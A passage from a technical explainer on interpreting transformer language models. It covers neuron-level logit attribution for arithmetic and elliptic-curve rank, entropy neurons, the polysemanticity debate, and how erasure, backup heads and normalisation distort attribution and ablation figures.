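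Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is one of the neurons that help the model answer "226 – 68 =" with 158. It responds to results between 150 and 180, so on its own it can't distinguish 158 from the 30 other numbers in that range. If a second neuron raised results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get support from both. A third neuron that raised results with 5 as the tens digit would leave only 158 with support from all three. Additive factual recall works on the same principle.

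Nikankin and colleagues listed many such rules, based on ranges, remainders and digit patterns. They assigned a neuron to a rule if at least 60% of the sums it responded to most fitted the rule. For neurons that promote answers directly, they used the sums the neuron contributed to most. They matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. With so many rules to choose from, some matches may be accidental, so the ablations are stronger evidence than the 91% figure.

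The first ablation set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy on sums that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other sums. The model still got most sums right because other rules supported the same answers.

The second ablation removed neurons from all the rules that a particular sum fits, which lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number from rules it doesn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training checkpoint tested. The effect comes from many neurons together, and one can predict which of them matter for a sum without running the model on it.

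The contributions also help to explain mistakes. When the model got a sum wrong, the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly lower than when it got a sum right, even though more neurons matched the sum on average. Results were broadly similar in Llama 3 70B and GPT-J. Models that split numbers into single digits may work differently, because they can handle one column at a time.

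### Elliptic curves

The split can also help when nobody knows in advance which layer to examine. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers to tell whether an elliptic curve, given by an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, has rank 0 or 1. The equation has finitely many rational solutions if the rank is 0 and infinitely many if it is 1. Each model's input was a sequence of 128 Frobenius traces $a_p$, each computed from the number of solutions modulo a prime $p$. The models were right about 99% of the time.

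Konda decomposed the difference between the two output logits by component in each of the 50 two-layer models. The second layer's MLP contributed the most, averaging 3.2 times the contribution of the first MLP and 7.5 times that of a single attention head. All the heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the logits. The model still needs the heads, because it makes its prediction at a special position that receives the traces only through attention. But the second MLP is the last component before the output, so its direct contribution is nearly its whole effect, which made it the sensible place to look at neurons.

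Konda did this in one representative model, whose second MLP has 512 neurons. He ranked the neurons once by how differently they fire on the two kinds of curve, and once by only the size of their projection onto the logit difference. He scored a group of neurons by the probability that it places a random curve of rank 0 above a random curve of rank 1, which is 0.5 by chance.

| Neurons | How their activations are combined | Score |
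| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 20 by difference in firing | Newly trained classifier | 0.992 |
| Top 5 by projection | The model's own weights | About 0.5 |
| Top 6 by projection | The model's own weights | 0.883 |
| Top 20 by projection | The model's own weights | 0.956 |

None of the ten neurons with the largest projections is among the top 100 by difference in firing. A neuron that fires equally on both kinds of curve adds the same amount to both, however large its projection. Multiplying the projection by the neuron's average activation wouldn't solve this. To find out how a model tells two cases apart, it is better to rank neurons by how much their contribution changes between them.

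Konda's comparison doesn't establish his conclusion that the model makes poor use of its own best neurons. In his abstract, Konda attributes both 0.992 and 0.956 to the same 20 neurons, but the method he describes selects different ones. And the complete model scores at least 0.999, so its overall use of the neurons can't be bad.

Of the 20 neurons whose firing differs most between the two ranks, 17 fire more on curves of rank 0 and three fire more on curves of rank 1. Together they add 9.71 to the logit difference in favor of rank 0 when the curve has rank 0, but only 1.19 when it has rank 1. The model therefore identifies rank 1 by the lack of a strong push towards rank 0. Even the three neurons that fire more on rank 1 push slightly towards rank 0. Removing one of them, neuron 405, lowered the logit difference by 0.026 on the curves where it fires, which confirms the direction of its effect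 but is a tiny change.

Konda reports no other neuron ablation. A new classifier can show that 20 neurons contain enough information to determine the rank, but not that the model relies on them. The causal evidence is therefore much weaker than for arithmetic.

The most interesting finding concerns what makes the neurons fire. Three of the top five weight the traces much as number theorists do in the Mestre–Nagao sum,

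$$S = \frac{1}{\log B}\sum_{p < B} \frac{a_p \log p}{p}$$

which leaves out a few exceptional primes and should approach ½ for curves of rank 0 and −½ for curves of rank 1 as $B$ grows. The rank correlation between the neurons' weights and $\log p / p$ is at least 0.997. This sounds more impressive than it is, because almost any weights that shrink steadily as $p$ grows would be in nearly the same order. For the strongest neuron, the ordinary correlation, which also depends on the sizes of the weights, is 0.952. That is better evidence that the neuron computes something close to this particular sum.

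## Neurons across a whole network

The searches for the " an" neuron and the arithmetic neurons started from a prediction and worked back to the neurons behind it. A survey instead projects every neuron's output vector onto the whole vocabulary. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this for five copies of GPT-2 medium, each with 98,304 neurons and trained from a different random starting point.

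### Three shapes of projection

Nobody can read that many token lists, so Gurnee and colleagues summarized each one by its shape. Let $p_v = w_n \cdot u_v$ be the projection of neuron $n$'s output vector onto the unembedding direction of token $v$, and let $\mu$ be the average of $p_v$ over the vocabulary. Then

$$\sigma^2 = \text{mean}\,(p_v-\mu)^2, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{\text{mean}\,(p_v-\mu)^3}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{mean}\,(p_v-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4}$$

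The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how widely the projections spread. Skew is positive if the extreme values are mostly high and negative if they are mostly low. Kurtosis is large when a few extreme tokens account for most of the spread. Here are invented examples with a vocabulary of 100 tokens:

| Kind of neuron | Projections | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | 3 for two tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.18 | 6.9 | 48 |
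| Suppression | −3 for two tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.18 | −6.9 | 48 |
| Partition | 1 for half the tokens, −1 for the other half | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| No clear pattern | A bell curve around 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 3 |

One prediction neuron in GPT-2 medium raises the logits of tokens for whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. One suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of tokens that don't, which shifts the prediction toward starting a new word rather than continuing the current one.

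Prediction neurons become common about halfway through the network and keep increasing until close to the end, where suppression neurons abruptly outnumber them. All five copies show this pattern. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same in five Pythia models, which suggests that GPT-2's shared embedding matrix doesn't cause it. They counted neurons using the cosine between the output vector and each unembedding direction, so the vector's partly arbitrary length didn't affect the count.

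Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set of tokens whose logits they lower. A neuron that lowers years, for example, is most active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues think such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines many neurons that raise or lower years into one better-calibrated estimate. On a prompt that continues with "1970", the split by neuron will therefore often show several neurons lowering the logit of the right answer, much as head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary". These neurons also qualify Geva and colleagues' conclusion that MLP layers build predictions mainly by promoting tokens, at least for the last layers.

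The sorting doesn't carry over directly to gated models. A gated neuron multiplies its output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ by

$$g_n = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the normalised residual stream and Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out, reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ changes nothing about what the neuron does. But it does reverse the skew, so whether such a neuron counts as a prediction or a suppression neuron is an accident of training.

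Gerstner and Schütze instead measured the cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$, which stays the same when both vectors change sign. Roughly, a positive cosine means that the neuron adds more of whatever it detects, and a negative one means that it removes some. In all 12 models they tested, including models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the median cosine is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. This resembles the shift to suppression in GPT-2's late layers, although what a neuron removes from the residual stream need not correspond to particular tokens.

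### Neurons that change only the model's confidence

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, number 945 in layer 23, fits none of these shapes. Its weights are the 15th largest in the model, yet its projections vary less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably doing something useful. This one has no later layers to act through, so it can only affect the final normalisation.

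The toy model from the start shows how this could work. Its components added up to 2.5, and dividing by the normalisation scale of 2 gave a logit difference of 1.25. If we add a neuron that writes a vector of size 1.5 (in the same units as the scale), at right angles to $d$ and everything else in the residual stream, the scale rises to $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$ and the logit difference falls to 1.0. If the neuron's output is also at right angles to the other unembedding directions, every logit difference shrinks by a fifth. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the model becomes less confident.

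The split by neuron gives this neuron a contribution of exactly 0. Its effect is to reduce every other contribution by a fifth, which is noticeable only by comparison with a second run.

Gurnee and colleagues called such units entropy neurons, because entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. When they artificially raised the neuron's activation, the scale rose sharply, the entropy usually rose too, and the rank of the true next token barely changed. A neuron in the previous layer writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886) and makes the model more confident.

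Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the entropy neurons in GPT-2 small write almost entirely along about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream. These directions have almost no effect on any logit.

To test the role of the final normalisation, they then replaced a neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the absolute change in loss, once with the normalisation recomputed and once with its scale frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, the change was much smaller with the scale frozen, in some cases only a small fraction of the full effect. Direct attribution also freezes the scale, so it misses the difference between the two results.

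Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. These neurons' average effect on the loss can be small. In GPT-2 medium, removing the three strongest lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%, according to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025).

Entropy neurons matter more when the model is very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the same 100 tokens of web text twice in a row, so that it could predict the second copy by induction. During the second copy, they kept the activation of neuron 2378 in layer 11 from rising above its average in the first. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence substantially.

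The induction heads help activate this neuron. When Stolfo and colleagues made head 5.1 attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation dropped substantially. Also restricting heads 5.5 and 6.9 in this way brought the activation close to its level during the first copy. These heads therefore help the model copy the next token and also limit its confidence, but direct attribution leaves out the second effect. On ordinary text, limiting confidence raises the loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it a lot when the model is confidently wrong, as when GPT-2 small gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes".

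It's less clear whether entropy neurons explain why chatbots differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used weights to pick ten entropy neurons from the last layer of each model. The base and post-trained models had mostly the same ones, with similar weights, so the study concluded that these neurons can't account for the difference. But this compares only what the neurons would write if they fired, and post-training could also change how strongly they fire.

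Stolfo and colleagues also described token frequency neurons, which raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. These neurons do act on the logits directly, but whether an attribution shows them depends on which candidates are compared. If two names are equally common, the effect cancels almost completely.

### Is a neuron a sensible unit?

The split computes a neuron's contribution correctly even if the neuron has no clear meaning. How useful the result is to a reader depends on whether someone can describe the neurons with the largest contributions, and for years most researchers doubted that anyone could. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual explanation was superposition, in which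 a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. This is why so much work uses sparse autoencoders and transcoders instead of neurons.

For each neuron in one copy of GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron in the other copies that fired on the same text, using 100 million tokens. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had a counterpart that clearly beat a random baseline, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small. They took this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most behavior, although the few neurons with counterparts usually had a clear interpretation. However, neurons without counterparts could also make sense, because two networks could divide up the same material differently.

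*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread its evidence. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, fires for cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. In language models, he attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons branching out into related material as they learn. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

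Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

That comparison mixes a change of model with a change of method. The 2023 figure was for GPT-2 XL, and *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Cammarata has since re-examined 500 random neurons from the same model and now thinks about 70% have one main meaning. Most of the rise therefore comes from better tools and different standards for what counts as one meaning. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on where one sets that standard, especially for weak activations. For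 example, a neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines.

According to IBTimes UK, in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked on both the Gurnee and the Stolfo studies, thinks Cammarata draws the line too loosely. Nanda also objects that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't rule out that it does something else, perhaps something dangerous, in combination with other neurons.

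Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks (experts) for each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Weak activations, which are the hardest to describe, therefore matter little on average, though an average could hide a rare case of the kind that worries Nanda. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a second model judged with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

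Their sparsity figure also leaves many neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Most of this dispute concerns what makes a neuron fire, but what the neuron writes matters more for direct attribution. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, looks at what neurons write. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raises the logit of "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by these inputs, and an automated description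 of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it covers only concepts contributed at the same time. A gated neuron's positive and negative activations could therefore mean quite different things without counting as a mixture. This matters little in an attribution for a single prompt, where the sign of the activation is known, but it is a reason not to give the neuron one label for all prompts.

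They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of them related to the fact. A short list of top neurons may therefore be readable but leave out much of the mechanism. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they tested neurons as tools for detecting harmful text and steering models. Neurons chosen without training generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods.

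*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons with sparse autoencoder features more directly, and finds that tracing a behavior through neurons takes no more units than tracing it through features. This removes one of the main reasons for preferring features, and neurons have the advantage of being part of the model itself, which a sparse autoencoder only approximates. Together, the 2026 results make a good case for reading the strongest neurons in a split, though the exact percentages deserve little weight.

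### Neurons that act from earlier positions

A neuron at an earlier position gets no credit in the split, because its effect counts towards the head that carries it forward. To work out that effect, take a neuron that fires at position $j$ and a later head that attends to $j$ from the predicting position. Part of what the head reads at $j$ is the neuron's output, $g_n w_n$. With every normalisation scale frozen, the neuron's contribution through that head is

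$$\frac{\alpha_j\, g_n\,(d \cdot W_O W_V w_n)}{\rho\,\rho_j}$$

where $\rho_j$ is the scale of the normalisation at the head's input.

A neuron can also affect the logit through several heads and MLP layers in succession. In *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues add up the effects along these routes by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the logit with respect to that activation. When computing the gradient, they treat attention weights and the nonlinear parts of the MLP layers as constants.

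They applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the first 128 tokens of 100 web documents. For the prediction at each position, they found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the logit of the actual next token. In layer 0, the top neuron was at a position before the predicting one more than half the time, so it could affect the prediction only through attention in later layers. Top neurons in later layers were more often at the predicting position.

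There are many earlier positions and only one current position, so "more than half" is less extreme than it sounds. If position made no difference, the top neuron would be at the current position only about 4% of the time in texts of this length. Layer-0 neurons at the current position are still far more likely to come first than those at any given earlier position.

The result makes sense given what the first layers do. Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons in the first two layers of GPT-2 medium fire for one particular word or word fragment and add detail to that token's embedding. Later layers of GPT-2 small identify tokens mainly from the first MLP layer's output, so any head that copies or suppresses an earlier word depends on early neurons at that word's position.

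Even this broader measure leaves out neurons that act by changing where a head attends. Gurnee and colleagues found several that make a head attend more to the first token of the text. Because the typical head reads almost nothing from that token, this in effect reduces the head's output. One is neuron 3594 in layer 4. When they removed its output from the input to head 5.0 alone, the head attended less to the first token and wrote a larger vector.

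## Where the figures mislead: erasure, backup heads and normalisation

The direct contributions of a model's components add up to the logit difference even when some of them are misleading. An early head can have a large positive contribution even though later heads cancel most of what it wrote. A head with a large contribution may also be dispensable, because other heads contribute more when it is removed. Since every component affects the scale of the final normalisation, removing one changes the contributions of all the rest.

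### Later heads that cancel an earlier one

A model's heads and neurons together have far more dimensions than the residual stream they write to. Elhage and colleagues therefore speculated that some components free up space by clearing information that later layers no longer need. A component can only add to the residual stream, so it has to clear information by adding the negative of what an earlier component wrote.

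Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a concrete case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. They tracked how much of each component's output was still present at later points. For a component's output $b$ and a residual stream $a$, they used the projection ratio

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

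which is 1 if all of $b$ is still there, 0 if none of it is, and negative if $a$ points against $b$.

Head 0.2 stood out because the ratio for its output, measured on 300 samples of training text, stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of those eight heads, 2.2 to 2.7, consistently write in the opposite direction to head 0.2's output. Together they remove a median of 90.7% of it. The middle half of cases runs from 70% to 113%, so they sometimes remove more than head 0.2 wrote.

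To test whether the layer-2 heads respond to head 0.2 or write in the opposite direction by coincidence, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the input those heads use to compute their value vectors, and changed nothing else. The ratio after layer 2's attention then stayed at 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on reading head 0.2's output.

The effect on attribution is large. Two direct contributions to the logit difference between the model's two leading candidates were measured at every position in 30 text samples: that of head 0.2, and that of the part of the layer-2 heads' output that depends on head 0.2. The correlation between them was −0.70, and the slope of the best-fitting line was −0.61. So if head 0.2 appears to add 1.0 to a logit difference, the layer-2 heads on average take away 0.61 of it. Someone who sorted the heads by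 contribution might report one helpful head and several harmful ones, even though most of what they had found was the model writing information and then erasing it.

Janiak and colleagues also set out to construct misleading examples. They picked four tokens whose unembedding directions align with head 0.2's output, and wrote a prompt for each that makes it the top prediction:

| Prompt | Top two candidates | Logit difference |
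| --- | --- | --- |
| It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the | "bottom", "top" | 1.07 |
| I went to university at Michigan | "State", "University" | 1.89 |
| A Python class definition that breaks off after "def" | two underscores, "get" | 3.02 |
| The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist | "Church", "church" | 0.94 |

Direct attribution gives head 0.2 a substantial contribution on all four prompts. But replacing the head's input with unrelated text of the same length hardly changed that contribution. The same replacement strongly affected the four other heads tested, which had the largest contributions on these prompts. Head 0.2 raises the logit of "bottom" relative to "top" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard.

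This last test shows that head 0.2 ignores the words of the prompt, but it doesn't show that later heads cancel its output. A head could raise "bottom" by the same amount everywhere without any erasure, and its contribution would be real, like a bias. The evidence for cancellation comes from the projection ratios and the correlation. The four tokens are hand-picked, so they don't indicate how often an ordinary user would run into the problem.

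Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, because averaging over these prompts can cancel an effect that is always in the same direction. They also recommend checking the result with activation patching, which replaces a component's output and lets the later layers respond.

Their evidence is limited to one head in one small model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found something similar on a much larger scale in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, where they compared the outputs of whole layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output partly opposes the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both outputs are equally long, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one wrote. In OLMo 7B, which has public training checkpoints, the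 pattern was absent after 5% of training and began to appear by 21%, so the model learns it.

GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, except for copy suppression by single heads such as 10.7. Because much of the work on direct attribution used GPT-2, the method may look safer than it is in newer models. Two things limit how much the opposition in those models distorts direct attribution. Patrawala and colleagues measured opposition across the whole residual stream, and much of it may be irrelevant to the two candidate tokens. The opposition is also strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, whereas large direct contributions mostly come from late ones.

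### When other heads make up for a missing one

When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, other heads that normally contribute little, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the right name. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which normally lower the right name's logit, also lowered it less.

Backup heads are hard to identify while the main heads are still working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads in GPT-2 small besides the three name movers by the effect of removing each one alone. One of the eight known backups outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. When the heads were ranked by how much more each one mattered after the name movers were removed, the figure rose to 94%.

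In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the top prediction with how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. They had expected it to be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

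To find out why, they recomputed every layer's direct contribution in the damaged model. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which often lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. When they removed attention layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all the response came from the MLP layers.

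Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model without dropout and the model still shows backup behaviour, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate two reasons why removing a component might change nothing. Here it is with an invented contribution of 2:

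| | Component | Later component | Output | Later component after removal | Output after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In both rows, the direct contribution is 2 and the effect of the ablation is 0. With erasure, the component made no difference to the output even before the ablation, whereas with self-repair it supplied the whole output and another component supplies it after the ablation. Distinguishing the two cases requires examining the later component before and after the ablation.

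A small ablation effect doesn't refute a large direct contribution, because the two measure different things and neither is a component's true importance. The direct contribution is what the component's own output added to the answer's logit in the run that took place, while the ablation effect is how much that logit changes when the component is removed and later components respond. The ablation effect can also be much larger than the direct contribution, as with the S-inhibition heads, which change where the name mover heads attend.

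### What does the repairing?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. Their definition is

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta c_h$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after ablation and $\Delta c_h$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

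Researchers have found self-repair for many later heads in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. When one of these heads is removed, other components usually make up for only part of its effect, and the amount varies a great deal from token to token. Sometimes they overcompensate, and the model does better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda divided the self-repair among later heads, later MLP layers and the final normalisation. They attribute about 30% to normalisation, but describe this as a share of the head's direct contribution in one passage and of the self-repair in another. They computed the figure only on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, and limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% before averaging because the raw values were extreme. They recommend treating it as a sign that normalisation contributes to self-repair, not as a precise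 measurement.

Rushing and Nanda give no overall share for the other components, but they examined neurons in the last MLP layer closely. A few neurons often account for much of that layer's repair. Most of these normally lower the correct token's logit, and lower it less after the ablation, when there is less to erase. When they ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct contribution in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairing neurons on more than 16% of tokens.

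*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives a clearer breakdown for GPT-2 XL. Removing ten retrieval heads reduced the answer's lead by 0.97 logits less than their direct contributions would suggest. Of this difference, 0.51 came from other heads and MLP layers that contributed more than before, and 0.46 came from weaker copy suppression and the change in normalisation. The split between backup and reduced suppression depends on how many heads are removed. With twenty or more removed, backup was at least twice as large.

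Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backup components respond to the main one all the time, not only when it fails, and that ablation merely makes this visible. They studied four models that judge whether a statement is true. In each, one or two neurons account for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of these neurons' signal in steps instead of deleting it. At 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component supported the right verdict.

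A component that switches on in an emergency should stay flat and then jump. For 68 of the 81 later components they tested (neurons and other single directions in the weights), the contribution instead followed a nearly straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

For 52 of these, $\gamma$ is negative, so the component supports the verdict more as the main signal weakens. In GPT-2 small's name task, the method could reach ten heads, and seven of them followed such a line, all with a negative slope.

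The two accounts can predict the same contributions when the signal is intact and when it is gone, but they differ in between. Suppose that $b$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −0.5. The component contributes 0 in a normal run and 0.5 when the signal is gone, just like a backup. At half signal strength it contributes 0.25, whereas a component that switches on only after a failure might still contribute nothing. The straight lines are decent evidence against sudden switching, although Ahmad and colleagues say that their test doesn't rule out other smooth curves. Their main results also come from a single task, and they selected components whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth.

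They attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The difference may arise because swapping a neuron's signal for the opposite one doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, while replacing a head's output with something unrelated often does.

Researchers don't yet know why training produces self-repair. McGrath and colleagues guess that training sometimes breaks parts of a network, which would reward robustness. Rushing and Nanda prefer the idea that each layer reduces whatever error remains in the current prediction. If a name mover has already written "Mary", repeating it in a later head would do little to reduce that error. As evidence, they report that the backup name movers start copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have such backups,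 so this idea can't explain every case.

Self-repair is a smaller problem for finding important components than for measuring their effects. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so these still stand out when other components make up for half their effect. A head is easier to miss if its importance is borderline, or on a narrow task where other components may make up for its whole effect.

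### A scale that changes when a component goes

In the worked example at the start, the head supplied 1.25 of a total of 2.5, and the normalisation scale was 2. The logit difference was therefore 1.25, and the head's direct contribution was 0.625. If we remove the head, keep the neurons' activations fixed, and the scale falls from 2 to 1.6, the new logit difference is 1.25 / 1.6, or 0.78. It has dropped by 0.47 rather than 0.625. A quarter of the head's contribution seems to have been recovered, although no other component changed its output.

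Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula. Applied to a logit difference $D$, with $\rho$ and $\rho'$ for the scale before and after the removal, it is

$$\Delta D = \left(\frac{\rho}{\rho'} - 1\right) D - \frac{\rho}{\rho'}\, c_h$$

The first term is the boost to the existing logit difference, 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.31. The second is the loss of the head's contribution, magnified by the smaller scale, −1.25 × 0.625 = −0.78. The sum is −0.47.

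The effect of ablating the head depends heavily on the other components. If they had supplied 5 before division instead of 1.25, the logit difference would have been 6.25 / 2 = 3.125 with the head and 5 / 1.6 = 3.125 without it, so ablation would have changed nothing even though the head contributes 0.625. If they had supplied more than 5, ablation would have raised the logit difference. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases in Pythia-160M when they set the output of a last-layer head to zero. No head or MLP layer in this model reads the output of the last attention layer, so only the normalisation could be responsible.

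The scale usually falls because a head's output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda measured this for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The scale fell on all of them when they replaced the output with zeros, on 98.75% when they used its average, and on 90.66% when they used its output on other text. They therefore advise against replacing outputs with zeros, or suggest freezing the normalisation during the ablation. Even small changes matter, since raising two tokens' logits by 2% widens the gap between them by 0.2 if they differ by 10.

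Some mathematical treatments leave out normalisation. *ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on editing facts in a model, includes a "strict linearity" theorem that each neuron's contribution to a logit is additive and independent of the other neurons. But the proof takes the logit to be the dot product of the token's unembedding direction with the final residual stream *before* normalisation. The paper's two models, GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, both normalise the residual stream first, so the theorem doesn't describe their logits.

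Freezing the scale makes the neurons' contributions additive again, but they still aren't independent, because removing one neuron changes the scale for all the others. The proof also holds every neuron's activation fixed, which Yang and colleagues' own experiments show is unrealistic. When they disabled the top 100 "query" neurons from two layers of GPT-J, the number of active "value" neurons in layers 17 to 19 fell from 77 to 17. Their editing results are experimental and don't depend on the theorem.

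### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

One can also remove the normalisation itself, as *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* did for all four sizes of GPT-2. The method replaces the varying scale in one normalisation layer with a constant, then fine-tunes the model briefly before moving on to the next. Removing all the normalisation layers at once damages the model beyond repair.

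The study used these models to measure how wrong frozen normalisation can be. For every head in GPT-2 small, it compared the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with its measured direct effect, using 1,000 texts. It measured that effect by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream, normalising again and recording how much the logit changed. This leaves the outputs of later heads and MLP layers unchanged, so any gap between the two figures comes from the normalisation.

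| Version of GPT-2 small | Average error, as a share of the average measured effect |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 49% |
| Fine-tuned, normalisation kept | 58% |
| Fine-tuned, normalisation removed | 0% |

The 0% was guaranteed, because the two calculations are algebraically identical once the scale is constant. The 49% is more informative but imprecise (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). It may also exaggerate the problem for a typical user, because it averages over all heads, not just the few with large contributions, and uses the logit of one token. That logit includes any amount shared by all the logits, which a change of scale also affects but which cancels in a logit difference.

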